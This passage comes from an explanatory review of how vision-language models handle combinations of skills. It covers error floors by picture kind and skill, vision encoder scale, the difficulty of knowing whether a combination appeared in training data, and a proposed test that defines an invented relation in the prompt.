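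They then sorted the questions by kind of picture and required skill, and estimated an error floor for 33 pairings. The skill explained 37% of the variation between floors, and the kind of picture explained 8%. The rest came from particular pairings or from errors in the estimates. The worst pairing was aerial pictures with scene reasoning, with a floor of 78%. Aerial pictures and scene reasoning each had an average floor of about 23%, and even their sum is only 46%, so nobody could have predicted from the averages how badly models did on the two together.

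This is a reason not to predict accuracy from averages, but it isn't direct evidence about combining skills, because a kind of picture is not a skill. The floors are extrapolated from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the study doesn't cover the strongest closed models. Some of the questions that no model could answer may have the wrong answer in the key. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so a score below 20% means the models consistently chose a particular wrong answer.

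The size of the vision encoder may matter as well. Zhao and colleagues count only the language model in N, although larger models often have larger encoders too. Lee and colleagues found that the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 was much better than smaller versions at locating the objects it named. Its encoder has 6 billion parameters, while theirs have 300 million. The apparent limit of scale may therefore come partly from scaling the language model rather than the encoder.

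### What counts as a new combination

All four explanations run into the problem that outsiders seldom know what a model trained on. A right or wrong answer to a composite question can mean quite different things:

| | The model trained on this combination | The combination was new to it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | it may be repeating what it practised | it generalised, guessed or took a shortcut |
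| Wrong answer | it didn't learn the combination well | it failed to generalise, or its single skills are weak |

With a closed model, a tester can see whether an answer is right but not whether the training data included that combination of skills. GPT-6 Astra's jump on BrickVision could come from a better general ability to compare objects or from new training on similar puzzles. The pictures were new, but the combination of skills may not have been. Yan and colleagues leave the cause open, and Kamath and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from closed models' scores. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the tester can't tell whether the model was trained on the combination it got wrong.

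Even when training data is open, it is hard to tell how many examples of a skill it contains. In LAION, 8.8% of captions contained a word associated with counting, but only 1.7% stated a count that the picture showed. A simple word search would overestimate the number of counting examples about fivefold. It would also miss examples in other forms, such as Molmo's coordinates.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. Willkomm and colleagues tested their network on two kinds of new rule. When the two halves of a rule had each occurred in training but never together, the network scored 95%, almost the same as on familiar rules. When the rules had an unfamiliar form, for example three inputs instead of two, it scored between 13% and 45%, although the prompt contained just as many examples.

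Researchers can control this fully only by training a model themselves, and such models are usually small. For a closed model, a tester could invent a relation and define it in the prompt, such as calling an apple "zorn" if it is closer to the box than to any other apple. The tester would first ask whether each apple is zorn, then ask how many are. The model can't have been trained to count by that word, though it may have been trained on something similar. It might identify every zorn apple correctly but give the wrong number, yet count the same apples correctly by a familiar relation such as "left of the box". The novelty of the combination would then be a much more plausible cause of the error than it is in existing benchmarks.
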